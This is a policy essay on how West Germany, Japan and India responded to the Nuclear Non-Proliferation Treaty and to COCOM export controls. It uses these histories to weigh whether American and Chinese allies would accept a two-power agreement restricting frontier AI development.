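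These readings protected almost everything West Germany already had. The American ambassador, George McGhee, said American deployments made West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world". American negotiators showed the readings to the Soviets, who did not object to them but did not endorse them.

The treaty's wording therefore let each superpower keep its own view of what NATO could do. Ambassador Swidbert Schnippenkötter, West Germany's commissioner for disarmament, called the ambiguity "a quite conscious dissent" between the two, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. The ambiguity helped negotiators agree on the text, but German opponents kept citing it as a reason to reject the treaty until the ratification debates of 1973 and 1974.

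The Americans also changed the draft. Malin records that most of the changes they put to the Soviets in April 1967 came directly from German requests. These included a clause requiring inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. Kiesinger reportedly felt he needed a time limit of perhaps 15 years to make the treaty acceptable to his party. The April draft had no time limit, but the final text set an initial term of 25 years.

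### Inspectors from Euratom

West Germany's most practical complaint was about inspection. The IAEA drew its inspectors from its member states, which included the Soviet Union. West Germany already admitted inspectors from Euratom, the atomic energy community it had formed with five other countries. Its government wanted to keep that system without adding a second one staffed partly by rivals.

In the end, the dispute was over one paragraph. The American draft of 3 April 1967 gave the IAEA and other inspection systems three years to agree on how the IAEA would check those systems' work. If they failed, IAEA inspection would apply automatically. West Germany saw that the Soviets could block an agreement until the deadline passed. On 19 April it proposed keeping the deadline but dropping the automatic fallback, and the United States accepted the next day.

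The final treaty lets non-nuclear states negotiate with the IAEA individually or as a group. The Euratom countries negotiated together and reached an agreement in 1973, under which the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's own inspectors. West Germany waited for this agreement before ratifying, and five of Euratom's six founding members deposited their ratifications on 2 May 1975. France, the sixth, had stayed out of the treaty.

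The MIRI draft contains no such arrangement for regional inspectors. West Germany spent six years avoiding Soviet inspectors in its power stations, and it would not have signed a treaty that gave the Soviet Union a veto over its laboratories.

### How hard did Washington push?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance alone may not keep an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the United States also had to threaten West Germany with military abandonment. As Miller (2016) summarises the argument in *Article Review 50*, a country under serious threat can never be sure that its patron will protect it in twenty years' time, so it has reason to want both protection and its own weapons. The patron must therefore threaten to leave if the ally pursues the bomb and promise to stay if it gives it up. The more the ally depends on the patron's forces, the better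 the threat works.

This would explain why 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection. There is also direct evidence of the threat in the German case, where President John F. Kennedy said privately that he would consider "hauling out" American forces if West Germany broke its 1954 promise, according to History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes*.

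Miller finds the case for American coercion convincing but raises two problems. Gerzhoy does not make clear how much assurance an ally needs along with the threat, and the decision to abandon the Multilateral Force seems to have weakened American assurances so much that Bonn became interested in nuclear weapons again. It is also unclear why allies would start a programme if they could foresee the pressure. Miller suggests that the United States only acquired a reputation for enforcing non-proliferation in the 1970s.

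The threat of abandonment fits the early 1960s, when Adenauer might still have pursued a weapon with France, better than it fits the final decision on the treaty. In September 1968 Kiesinger had the Foreign Office examine what would happen if West Germany refused to sign. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, thought the alliance would be severely tested but would survive. Schnippenkötter expected little more than annoyance among American Democrats. Neither wrote as if the Americans were about to withdraw their troops. But both men opposed the treaty and had an interest in playing down the risks, and another official gave a different assessment.

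Schrafstetter, a historian, puts more weight on West Germany's fear of isolation and its Nazi past. The far-right National Democratic Party entered several state parliaments between 1966 and 1968, while foreign critics watched whether West Germany would let its time limit for prosecuting Nazi murderers expire. A government analysis warned that the party's gains and a refusal to sign together "could lead to complete international isolation". The party also gave Kiesinger a reason to wait, because the CDU and CSU feared that signing before the autumn 1969 election would cost them votes on the right.

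Alexander Lanoszka's study of American allies, *Atomic Assurance*, offers a third explanation. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, he argues that coercion mattered less than scholars assume and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its patron gave the patron better leverage. Strauß's letter hints at this leverage. He had heard that the United States was threatening to withhold enriched fuel from German reactors, though he did not claim to know that the threat was real.

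These explanations are compatible. Protection made it easier to accept going without the bomb, and American threats made it dangerous to seek one. Fear of isolation made it hard to stay out of a treaty that most of Europe wanted. Even with these pressures, the country signed only after its government changed.

### Brandt signs

Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, had argued since the summer of 1968 that the credibility of détente depended on joining the treaty. Strauß was prepared to end the CSU's alliance with the CDU to prevent it. Kiesinger avoided a break by postponing the decision until after the election of 28 September 1969. Brandt then formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, without the CDU or CSU, and his government signed on 28 November.

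When West Germany signed the treaty, it attached a note and a declaration setting out its conditions. Among other things, it stated that it relied on NATO for its security and that the treaty must not hinder European unification. Signing was also an early step in Brandt's new policy towards the East, which led to a treaty with Moscow in 1970.

Even then, few people in Bonn liked the treaty. An American diplomat had written in 1967 that none of Bonn's 50 or 60 top politicians and officials supported it. They formally and fully recognised the Soviet Union's privileged status, and most did so because they saw no better choice.

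Other American allies had doubts. Italy disliked the "second-class status" of non-nuclear states, as History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reports. Australia's prime minister wanted to keep a "nuclear option", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Canada, Denmark and Norway, which had no such ambitions, ratified within eight months.

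### The Soviet Union's allies

Moscow had an easier task. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia all signed on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened. Like Moscow, they wanted the treaty mainly to keep the bomb out of West German hands. Poland had pressed this point harder than the Soviets had. In 1963 its leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected when Nikita Khrushchev considered a treaty that would have left room for the Multilateral Force.

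| Ally | Patron | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Soviet Union | July 1968 | June 1969 |
| Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union | July 1968 | July 1969 |
| East Germany | Soviet Union | July 1968 | October 1969 |
| Romania | Soviet Union | July 1968 | February 1970 |
| Australia | United States | February 1970 | January 1973 |
| Italy | United States | January 1969 | May 1975 |
| West Germany | United States | November 1969 | May 1975 |

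Soviet allies had little freedom to refuse. Seven weeks after Czechoslovakia signed, Soviet-led forces invaded to end its political reforms, and they were still there when the country ratified the treaty. The speed of the allies' ratifications is weak evidence of how they would have chosen on their own.

Romania, which had no Soviet troops on its soil, did bargain. Like West Germany, it made its objections mainly to its own patron, in this case the Soviet Union. It wanted firmer disarmament duties for the nuclear powers and a promise that they would never use nuclear weapons against states that had none. At a Warsaw Pact meeting in Sofia in March 1968, it refused to endorse the draft with the other members. The final text moved only slightly towards its demands, but Romania still signed on the first day.

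### Signing in three capitals

The two German states posed a legal problem as well as a political one. West Germany claimed to speak for all Germans and did not recognise East Germany. If both joined the same treaty, East Germany could present this as proof that the West had accepted it as a state.

The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, had already found a way around this. Treaties usually have one depositary, which keeps the text, receives signatures and ratifications, and notifies the other parties. The American, British and Soviet governments are all depositaries of the test-ban treaty. Any state could sign in Washington, London or Moscow, and one signature was enough.

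East Germany signed in Moscow. Britain and the United States told the Soviet Union that they would not confirm that signature in London or Washington, so Western governments could say that they had no treaty relations with a state they did not recognise, while the East Germans had still promised not to test. Adenauer's West German government signed reluctantly, and only after weeks of consultation and public declarations from London and Washington.

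The NPT uses the same three depositaries. When West Germany signed in 1969, it declared that its signature did not imply recognition of East Germany or create legal relations with it. Officials also saw the choice of capital as a possible bargaining tool. In 1968 Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow, suggested that Bonn sign in London and Washington under certain conditions but delay signing in Moscow until Soviet behaviour improved.

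The device works because parties to these treaties mostly promise not to do certain things at home. East and West Germany did not have to vote together or inspect each other. An AI treaty could likewise let Taiwan sign in Washington, but Beijing would have to agree to a text open to Taiwan, and it would be much less willing to do so than Washington was to accept one open to East Germany. The device would also be less useful where a treaty body, such as the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, has to deal with each member directly.

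### A cartel with many willing customers

Both superpowers worked hard to win over their own allies, and both wanted to rule out a West German bomb. Scholars had described the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which states renounce the bomb in return for benefits, or as a cartel of the states that already had it. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that it was both. In their view, the superpowers had to collude to coerce some states into compliance, but could do so only because most other states complied voluntarily.

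On this account, the superpowers colluded because they had seen proliferation weaken their alliances. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until 1959, and China then became an open rival. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. A nuclear ally was harder to control, so each superpower had its own reasons to keep its allies from going nuclear, and each gained if the other did the same. Washington therefore dealt with Bonn and Rome, and Moscow with Warsaw and East Berlin.

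Coe and Vaynman document collusion in both the negotiation and the enforcement of the treaty. The data they assembled on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply support the theory's predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

Data on reactions are better evidence of how the superpowers behaved than of why other governments signed. Many states had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, and it is hard to say how many of the rest would have tried without the treaty. The superpowers also made large exceptions for their own clients when they had more urgent priorities. In 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to join. In the 1980s it resumed aid to Pakistan while Pakistan's weapons programme continued, because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviets in Afghanistan.

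The West German case also qualifies the theory. Bonn changed the treaty's text and delayed for years, which few targets of a cartel can do. The term "collusion" overstates how far Washington and Moscow had settled the outcome between themselves.

Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own guarantees and threats to bring largely their own allies into a universal treaty. Acceptance still crossed bloc lines, since West Germany recognised both arsenals. It never had to trust the Soviet Union to do so, because it relied on American promises.

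A two-holder agreement on AI could in principle work the same way. Japan would not have to trust China if the United States gave it good enough reasons to sign. But allies would have to give up more than they did under the NPT. That treaty gave the Soviet Union a recognised status but no veto over German industry, whereas the MIRI draft would give China a veto over Japanese and European industry.

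### Do AI patrons have comparable guarantees?

The American guarantee to West Germany was credible partly because hundreds of thousands of American troops lived there and American warheads were stored in German depots. Washington could not have withdrawn them overnight without everyone noticing. Nothing comparable secures allies' access to American AI, as the order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

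The closest equivalent to stationed warheads would be American models running in data centres on allied soil, under joint guard and on terms Washington could not easily revoke. Allies could then keep using existing systems during a dispute with Washington. Trump has said he opposes American data centres abroad, which makes such an arrangement less likely.

Consultation would be much easier to provide. The United States kept control of all its nuclear weapons when NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group. A similar group could give allies advance notice of decisions about frontier models and some say in how the United States used them in a crisis. Pax Silica's proposed working groups on AI security might grow into something like this, though so far they are mainly about protecting technology.

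The other concessions to Bonn also have plausible counterparts for AI. Washington could publish its reading of an AI treaty, confirming that it lets allies host and use American models. The EU already has an AI Office that supervises developers of the largest models, and an international body could verify the office's findings as the IAEA verifies Euratom's. Japan, South Korea and Australia do not belong to such a regional body.

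The treaty's protection for civil industry would be harder to copy for AI. West Germany could renounce bombs and keep its power stations because the two were different products, even if they shared some technology. The same frontier model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A limit on training would restrict both uses, and an ally would want compensation for the lost commercial value.

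China has much less to offer than the Soviet Union had. It defends none of its WAICO partners, so it would have to win them over mostly with models and computing power.

These guarantees also need maintenance. West Germany accepted non-nuclear status on the assumption that American protection would last. Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*, writes that signing the treaty only "seemingly settled" the question of a German bomb. If allies can lose confidence in a patron that has kept troops on their soil for more than half a century, their confidence in a newer promise of access to software would probably be more fragile.

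### Do they have comparable pressure?

The United States may have more technological leverage over its allies now than it had in the 1960s, because they depend on its chips and cloud services. If Lanoszka is right that technological reliance restrains allies better than threats to withdraw troops do, this is also the more useful kind of leverage.

That leverage weakens with use, though, because each use gives allies more reason to build an alternative. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands signed an agreement in March 1970 to enrich uranium together, which gave them a source of reactor fuel that the United States did not control. European governments are now trying to do something similar with semiconductors. An advanced chip industry takes longer to build than a centrifuge plant, so American pressure could work for some years.

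China could put heavy pressure on indebted neighbours, but it has little leverage over Russia or over partners that buy their hardware from American companies. To bring its partners into an agreement, China would need American cooperation on chip supplies more than the Soviet Union ever needed American help with Poland.

The larger difference is that by 1966 both superpowers had decided that a West German bomb was worse than a quarrel with an ally, while neither the United States nor China has made a similar decision about AI in friendly countries. Both are promoting their own AI abroad, and neither is pressuring friendly countries not to train their own models.

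An AI agreement would also require allies to stop work they have already begun. When West Germany signed the nuclear treaty, it had no bomb programme to close and had spent the previous 15 years keeping its promise not to produce nuclear weapons. The EU and South Korea are already spending public money on large-scale AI. Asking them to stop would be closer to asking France to disarm in 1968, which nobody seriously tried.

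Finally, the process was slow. West Germany ratified the treaty more than eight years after the superpowers agreed on its main wording in late 1966, and there might not be that much time to arrange an AI halt. But West Germany kept its earlier pledge throughout, so its long argument over recognition did not delay its compliance. Patrons who wanted a quick AI halt could try to secure their allies' compliance first, through chip supplies and informal assurances, and argue over a treaty later.

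## Why did Japan join a treaty that recognised China's bomb, while India refused?

Japan and India had a different problem with the NPT from West Germany's because their rival was China. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, took no part in the negotiations and denounced the treaty, which still recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976, while India has never signed. The United States had promised to protect Japan, and India had no comparable promise, so comparing the two is a rough test of whether a country can accept a rival's privilege when it has an ally it trusts to protect it.

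### How the treaty recognised China without naming it

Article IX, paragraph 3 of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The clause names no countries (English text in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). China qualified because of its 1964 test. Only five countries had tested by the cut-off date, so no others could qualify.

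Under the treaty, a country that first tested after the 1967 cutoff is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many warheads it builds. This includes India, which first tested in 1974. Amending the definition requires the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that has joined, so China has been able to block any change in India's favour since it joined in 1992.

Until then the treaty recognised China as a nuclear power but placed no duties on it. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the UN's official text, bans transfers of nuclear weapons only by the nuclear powers that have joined, so the ban did not bind China. China also had no seat at the conferences where the parties review the treaty. By joining, Japan and India would therefore have recognised a rival that had given them nothing in return but also gained no say in their affairs.

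### Japan's conditions

After China's test, some Japanese politicians called openly for a Japanese bomb, and the Cabinet Research Office commissioned a study of the possibility. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* follows the argument through 27 documents from the Foreign Ministry's archive. In December 1966 the ministry wrote that Japan wanted all nuclear-weapon states, including China and France, to join the treaty and accept a clear duty to disarm.

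Japan wanted China to join the treaty but signed without it. Takeda finds that Japan regarded two other conditions as indispensable. The United States had to remain free to bring nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency, and the two governments had to remain free to consult about them. Both protected the American nuclear umbrella, the promise to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

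Another ministry memorandum from the same month explained why Japan should not build its own bomb. The United States would try to deter a Chinese attack, and a Japanese bomb would weaken the alliance by appearing to show distrust of the American promise. Japan could not buy a bomb either, because the only possible seller was the United States, which the treaty would bar from selling one whether or not Japan joined.

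### Ten years of argument

The treaty was unpopular in Tokyo despite the American nuclear umbrella. Japan's nuclear industry feared that inspectors would leak its secrets. In July 1969 Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington, sent home a cable arguing against joining. He suggested that Japan use its signature as a bargaining chip in talks on the return of Okinawa, which the United States still governed. He also thought that Japan and West Germany could stay outside the treaty and use their ability to build bombs to press the nuclear powers to disarm.

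That September Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told Foreign Minister Kiichi Aichi that he could not understand why the only country to have suffered atomic bombing was unwilling to sign the treaty. According to The Japan Times' *Japan opted out of nukes in '69* (2007), Aichi replied that Japan was capable of arming itself with nuclear weapons, and he left open whether it would sign.

Japan signed on 3 February 1970, a month before the treaty entered into force. Once the treaty was in force, Japan would have had to sign and ratify at the same time. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had agreed to Japan signing only on condition that the party could review the treaty carefully before ratification.

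The review lasted years. In 1973 the United States proposed that a joint statement include a Japanese promise to ratify the treaty. Japanese officials refused, citing opposition in the LDP. The government said publicly that the nuclear powers had to make progress on disarmament first, but declassified documents indicate that it did not want to upset LDP members who favoured a Japanese bomb, according to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008).

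Most of the recorded Japanese objections to the treaty had little to do with China. In August 1974 the Foreign Ministry summarised opponents' complaints that the treaty would make the superior status of the United States and the Soviet Union permanent and take away Japan's "free hand" to acquire nuclear weapons. The Japanese Communist Party warned of permanent subordination to the United States. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, also attributes much of Japan's hesitation to the treaty's discriminatory nature, which India famously objected to as well.

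### What the American umbrella did for ratification

The Wilson Center's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975) is a translation of the Foreign Ministry's internal case for ratifying. The ministry conceded that the treaty was unequal, but argued that it only recognised "the reality of the international community that some countries actually possess nuclear weapons". The ministry thought the freedom to build a bomb gave Japan little bargaining power because nobody expected it to build one. If Japan ever needed nuclear weapons to survive, it could withdraw with three months' notice.

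On security, the ministry mainly cited the alliance with the United States, which it said continuously guaranteed Japan's safety. It added that Japan had established diplomatic relations with Beijing in 1972. By then China had become less frightening, although it was more heavily armed.

The ministry also had a commercial reason. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, and American contracts since 1971 had allowed Washington to stop deliveries that conflicted with its treaty obligations. In practice, Japan cared most about equality with Western Europe. In 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same methods as Euratom.

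This paper argued for a decision its writers wanted, so it is a poor guide to which reason mattered most. The negotiations inside the LDP are better evidence. In April 1975 Yasuhiro Nakasone, the party's secretary-general, still saw the security of non-nuclear states as an obstacle. Officials had already considered asking other powers for reassurance but saw little prospect of getting it, because Beijing opposed the treaty and Moscow might demand that Japan give up its American alliance in return.

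Japanese officials hesitated to ask the United States to repeat its promise to defend Japan, because ratification might then look like the result of American pressure. The politicians wanted the promise repeated anyway. Kiichi Arita, who chaired the party's national security commission, got Prime Minister Takeo Miki to agree to issue a joint statement on the alliance when Miki visited Washington that summer. Arita wanted to use the statement in "settling the Party regarding NPT ratification", according to the Wilson Center translation of the meeting's record. In August President Gerald Ford reaffirmed that the United States would defend Japan against nuclear as well as conventional attack.

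The Diet, Japan's parliament, approved the treaty in May 1976, and Japan ratified it on 8 June. Ford (1976), in *Statement on the Japanese Diet's Approval for Ratification of the Treaty*, called the vote "a singularly important event in the life of the treaty". The American promise had given the leadership an answer to the most serious security objection, though it had not persuaded every opponent.

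### India looks for a guarantee

India's quarrel with China was more recent and more direct than Japan's. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, two years before China's nuclear test, and the border remained in dispute. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, then a young opposition politician, argued in the 1960s that a Chinese bomb would change the military balance in the region. Oak (2026) recounts that he was willing to discuss whether India could afford a bomb, but told the government not to "talk of morality, non-violence, and Gandhiji".

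India had no ally to turn to, because its policy of non-alignment ruled out joining either superpower's bloc. In 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's secretary, L. K. Jha, visited the main capitals to seek credible security guarantees that didn't require an alliance, but he failed to get them. According to *NPT@50*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the nuclear powers preferred a general assurance through the United Nations, available to states that signed the treaty.

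That assurance was UN Security Council *Resolution 255*, adopted on 19 June 1968. The Council recognised that nuclear aggression, or the threat of it, against a non-nuclear state would require it to act immediately under the UN Charter. It also welcomed the intention of "certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance to any non-nuclear party to the treaty that was attacked or threatened in this way. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had declared this intention two days earlier. Ten members voted in favour, and Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained.

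For India, the offer had several weaknesses. It protected only parties to the treaty, so India would have to renounce the bomb before it could claim any help. The three powers did not say what assistance they would give. They also promised to act in accordance with the UN Charter, which lets any permanent member veto Security Council action. The government on Taiwan held China's seat in 1968, but Beijing took it over in 1971 and could then have vetoed any Council action to protect India against China.

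During the Council's debate, one delegate said that some non-nuclear states already had assurances through treaties with a nuclear power, while strictly non-aligned states were reluctant to consider such ties (the full quotation is in the UN Security Council record). He thought the resolution was the best answer possible at the time. Japan could accept the resolution's weaknesses because it had a treaty with the United States. In 1975, Japanese officials considered asking the Council to reaffirm the resolution but dismissed the idea as unrealistic.

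### Was India's objection to China or to discrimination?

India's main public objection to the treaty was that it was discriminatory. In 1965, India and other non-aligned countries had proposed that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals in return for other countries not acquiring nuclear weapons. The draft treaty required much less of the nuclear powers. They also planned to sell other countries "peaceful" nuclear explosions as a service, for uses such as excavation, which India condemned as "atomic apartheid".

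In *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note to the prime minister, Husain (1968) listed India's grounds for refusing the treaty. It did not stop the nuclear powers from enlarging their arsenals and had no proper link to disarmament. It would hamper peaceful nuclear work in other countries, and only those countries would have to accept inspection. Husain described discrimination as India's main "publically stated" objection, so India may have had others it did not state. The note itself was about security assurances. A committee of senior officials had advised voting against part of the proposed resolution on them, but India took the milder course and abstained.

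Thirty years later Vajpayee, by then prime minister, gave a different account. He told parliament that India had sought guarantees in the 1960s, had not received them, and "as a result" had made clear that it could not sign. *Statements by India* (1998), a collection from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, includes the speech. Vajpayee was defending nuclear tests he had just ordered, so he had a strong reason to emphasise danger over principle. But India did send the missions of 1967, and a government that cared only about equality would have had little reason to do so.

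Other countries' choices help separate the two motives. Japan, West Germany and Italy all had American protection and joined the treaty despite resenting its inequality, so resentment alone doesn't explain India's refusal. Argentina and Brazil also called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out until the 1990s, although neither bordered a nuclear-armed enemy. A government can evidently refuse for decades over discrimination without facing a rival like China.

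Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that India received implicit support against China from the superpowers in the 1960s and 1970s, which made acquiring the bomb less urgent. If he is right, India had something like an unofficial nuclear umbrella and still refused the treaty. The support may have been enough for India to postpone building a weapon but too uncertain for it to promise never to build one. In 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union that provided for consultation if either country was attacked. India tested a nuclear device less than three years later, though it called the explosion peaceful.

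Most plausibly, India's two objections reinforced each other. Its leaders sincerely objected to the treaty's discrimination and could defend that position abroad on principle, while the threat from China made it dangerous to compromise. A firm security guarantee might have persuaded India to sign in 1968, but nobody offered one, so it is impossible to know.

### The tests of 1998 and Pakistan

According to Kennedy, India's position worsened when Soviet support faded in the late 1980s and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's diplomatic initiatives failed. India built an undeclared arsenal. In 1995 the treaty's members extended the treaty indefinitely, which made the privileged status of the five nuclear states permanent. India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998.

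On 12 May Vajpayee wrote to President Bill Clinton to explain India's nuclear tests. The letter did not name China, though people often say it did. It referred to "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders" that had attacked India in 1962 and had helped another neighbour to acquire nuclear weapons secretly, clearly meaning China and Pakistan. American officials leaked the letter, which caused a bitter exchange with Beijing, as Outlook India's *Rogue Letter* describes.

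The letter is weaker evidence of motive than its fame suggests. Vajpayee was writing to an American president who might be expected to sympathise with fear of China. Three days later the government told the press that its tests were "not directed against any country". An opposition politician, Palaniappan Chidambaram, accused the government of inventing a new threat. Relations with China had improved over the previous decade, as Vajpayee acknowledged to Clinton. The loss of Soviet backing, which Kennedy emphasises, explains the timing of the tests better than any new Chinese action.

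Vajpayee told parliament that India was now a nuclear-weapon state and that this was not "a status for others to grant". India still did not qualify as one under the treaty's definition, and it has remained outside the treaty.

Pakistan refused because India did. It also abstained on Resolution 255, but it had little objection to China's status, since China was its friend. It feared binding itself while India stayed free. In 1979 it proposed that the two countries join together, but India would not accept an arrangement for South Asia that left China's arsenal untouched. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998. It had joined American alliances in the 1950s, but these did not reassure it about India, because the United States had stopped supplying arms to both sides when the two countries fought in 1965.

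### How much can two countries show?

The cases of Japan and India suggest that a government can recognise a rival's privilege if it trusts a patron to protect it from that rival. If it has no such patron, the rival's recognition may be nearly enough to make it refuse. Pakistan's refusal also supports this, although its problem was that India, its neighbour, would not sign.

A comparison of two countries cannot prove this, and Japan and India differed in other ways. Japan had suffered two atomic bombings, and in 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō declared that it would not make or possess nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Signing the treaty mostly confirmed this policy. The sea also separated Japan from China, while Indian and Chinese soldiers faced each other in the mountains. Japan's planned reactors needed American enriched uranium, whereas India was designing most of its reactors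 to run on natural uranium.

Timing also mattered, because Japan ratified after it had normalised relations with Beijing and after relations between the superpowers had improved. India and China, by contrast, did not exchange ambassadors between the early 1960s and 1976.

India's lack of a patron may not explain its refusal, because India chose not to have one. The desire for independence that kept it out of alliances could also have kept it out of the treaty, even if it had been offered a security guarantee.

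Sweden also fits the theory poorly. It was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and it had worked on its own nuclear weapon, yet it ratified the treaty in January 1970. Swedish leaders may have expected Western help in a war despite their neutrality, but India had some grounds for similar hopes. A country without a security guarantee is more likely to refuse the treaty, but it may still join.

### Who is in Japan's position today, and who is in India's?

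Japan is still in much the same position, as are South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. All four have defence treaties with the United States and reasons to fear China. If the nuclear case is a guide, they could accept China as a privileged holder of frontier AI, provided they trusted the American promise to protect them. So far, that promise does not cover access to AI.

China would also have far more power over them than it had over Japan in 1976, when it was outside the treaty and could not use it against anyone. China has since joined, and in April 2026 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked the treaty's members to discuss Japan's "dangerous inclination toward acquiring nuclear weapons" at their review conference. It also wanted them to press Japan not to let in other countries' nuclear weapons, although Tokyo had insisted in 1966 on keeping the right to do so. This was only diplomatic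 pressure, whereas the MIRI draft would give China vetoes.

Vietnam is closer to India's old position. It has a maritime dispute with China, fought a war with it in 1979 and avoids military alliances. It has nevertheless signed up to WAICO, where China has no veto. Iran is in a similar position with the two powers reversed, since it fears the United States and has no security guarantee from China. It would have strong reasons to refuse an American veto over its computing, although it joined the NPT and is still a party.

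India has moved closer to the United States since 1998. It belongs to Pax Silica but not to WAICO. But the United States has no treaty duty to defend it, and 20 Indian soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops on the disputed border in 2020. India is also paying for its own AI models and shared computing under a national programme approved in 2024. A draft that recognised China as a holder and asked India to go no further would revive both of India's old objections.

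China has already used a veto against India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and decide by consensus. In 2008 the group exempted India from its ban on civil nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT, after the United States lobbied heavily and China did not hold out. In return, India opened its civil reactors to IAEA inspectors and restated its moratorium on tests. It has thus accepted some of the treaty's limits without recognising the five nuclear powers the treaty privileges. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China blocked the application, arguing that members should have signed the NPT.

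## What could two rival restraint blocs restrain, and what could they not?

If most states accept only their own patron's privilege in AI and no joint agreement follows, the United States and China could still each lead a restraint bloc. Members of each bloc would limit AI development or exports among themselves and towards outsiders. Washington might decide which allies could buy chips in large numbers, which customers could use the strongest American models and which laboratories could train new ones. Beijing might license exports of Chinese models and supply only partners that promised not to pass them on. Neither bloc would admit the other's inspectors or be bound by its rules.

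The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and in October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of its best models. But neither Pax Silica nor WAICO limits what its members may train, so today's restrictions apply almost entirely to outsiders.

### The embargo committee in Paris

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. They agreed to set it up in November 1949, and it operated from Paris until March 1994. By then its 17 members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

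COCOM had no founding treaty, and its members kept its proceedings secret. They agreed by consensus on three lists, covering arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Each government enforced the lists under its own law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the East could ask for an exception, which any other member could block.

The consensus rule favoured shorter lists. At first Washington wanted an embargo broad enough to hold back the whole Soviet economy, while Western European governments, which had long traded with the East, wanted to cover only goods with clear military value. The members cut the lists sharply in 1954, and in 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules that had applied to China. During the détente of the 1970s the United States itself used exceptions more than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 it persuaded its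 allies to stop granting them for the Soviet Union, a policy that lasted for most of the 1980s.

Neutral states left a gap in the export controls, because a Soviet buyer could order through Zurich or Stockholm. Washington closed much of it with private bargains. In 1951 Switzerland agreed to restrict strategic exports to the East while remaining neutral in public, and Sweden cooperated informally. In the 1980s the United States offered neutral countries easier access to American technology if they adopted controls like COCOM's. Neutral governments depended on American supplies, so most found it easier to cooperate than to refuse.

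### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of COCOM's rules involved firms from two loyal members. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape a metal surface along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to cut ship propellers. Precisely shaped blades make less noise, which helps a submarine avoid detection.

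COCOM's rules banned the export of such machines, so the sellers lied. Toshiba Machine's export papers described a much simpler two-axis model, and Japanese officials approved the sale. In late 1985 an employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal wrote to COCOM about it. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and closed the matter. American officials kept pressing, and in 1987 Japanese police made arrests.

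Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The harshest response came from Washington, where members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol and a 1988 law barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years. Japan and Norway tightened their enforcement, but the machines stayed in Leningrad.

It is much less clear how much the sale helped the Soviet navy. Its submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, partly because the American spy John Walker had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian investigators also found that other Western European firms had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment since the 1970s, so the bloc's rules had been failing to stop such sales for about ten years before anyone outside the trade noticed.

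### Did the embargo work?

Most historians doubt that COCOM did much to slow Soviet economic growth. The Soviet Union could make most basic goods itself, and it struggled to absorb the Western technology it obtained. The embargo probably did more to delay particular military technologies, especially in computing and microelectronics, where Soviet industry spent decades copying older American designs. Nobody can say how much of that lag came from the embargo and how much from Soviet planning.

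The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues in *Economic Containment* (1992) that CoCom's members cooperated well on a narrow list of militarily important goods and badly on broad economic warfare. He also puts great weight on American conduct, because allies saw little reason to be strict when Washington sought exceptions for its own exporters.

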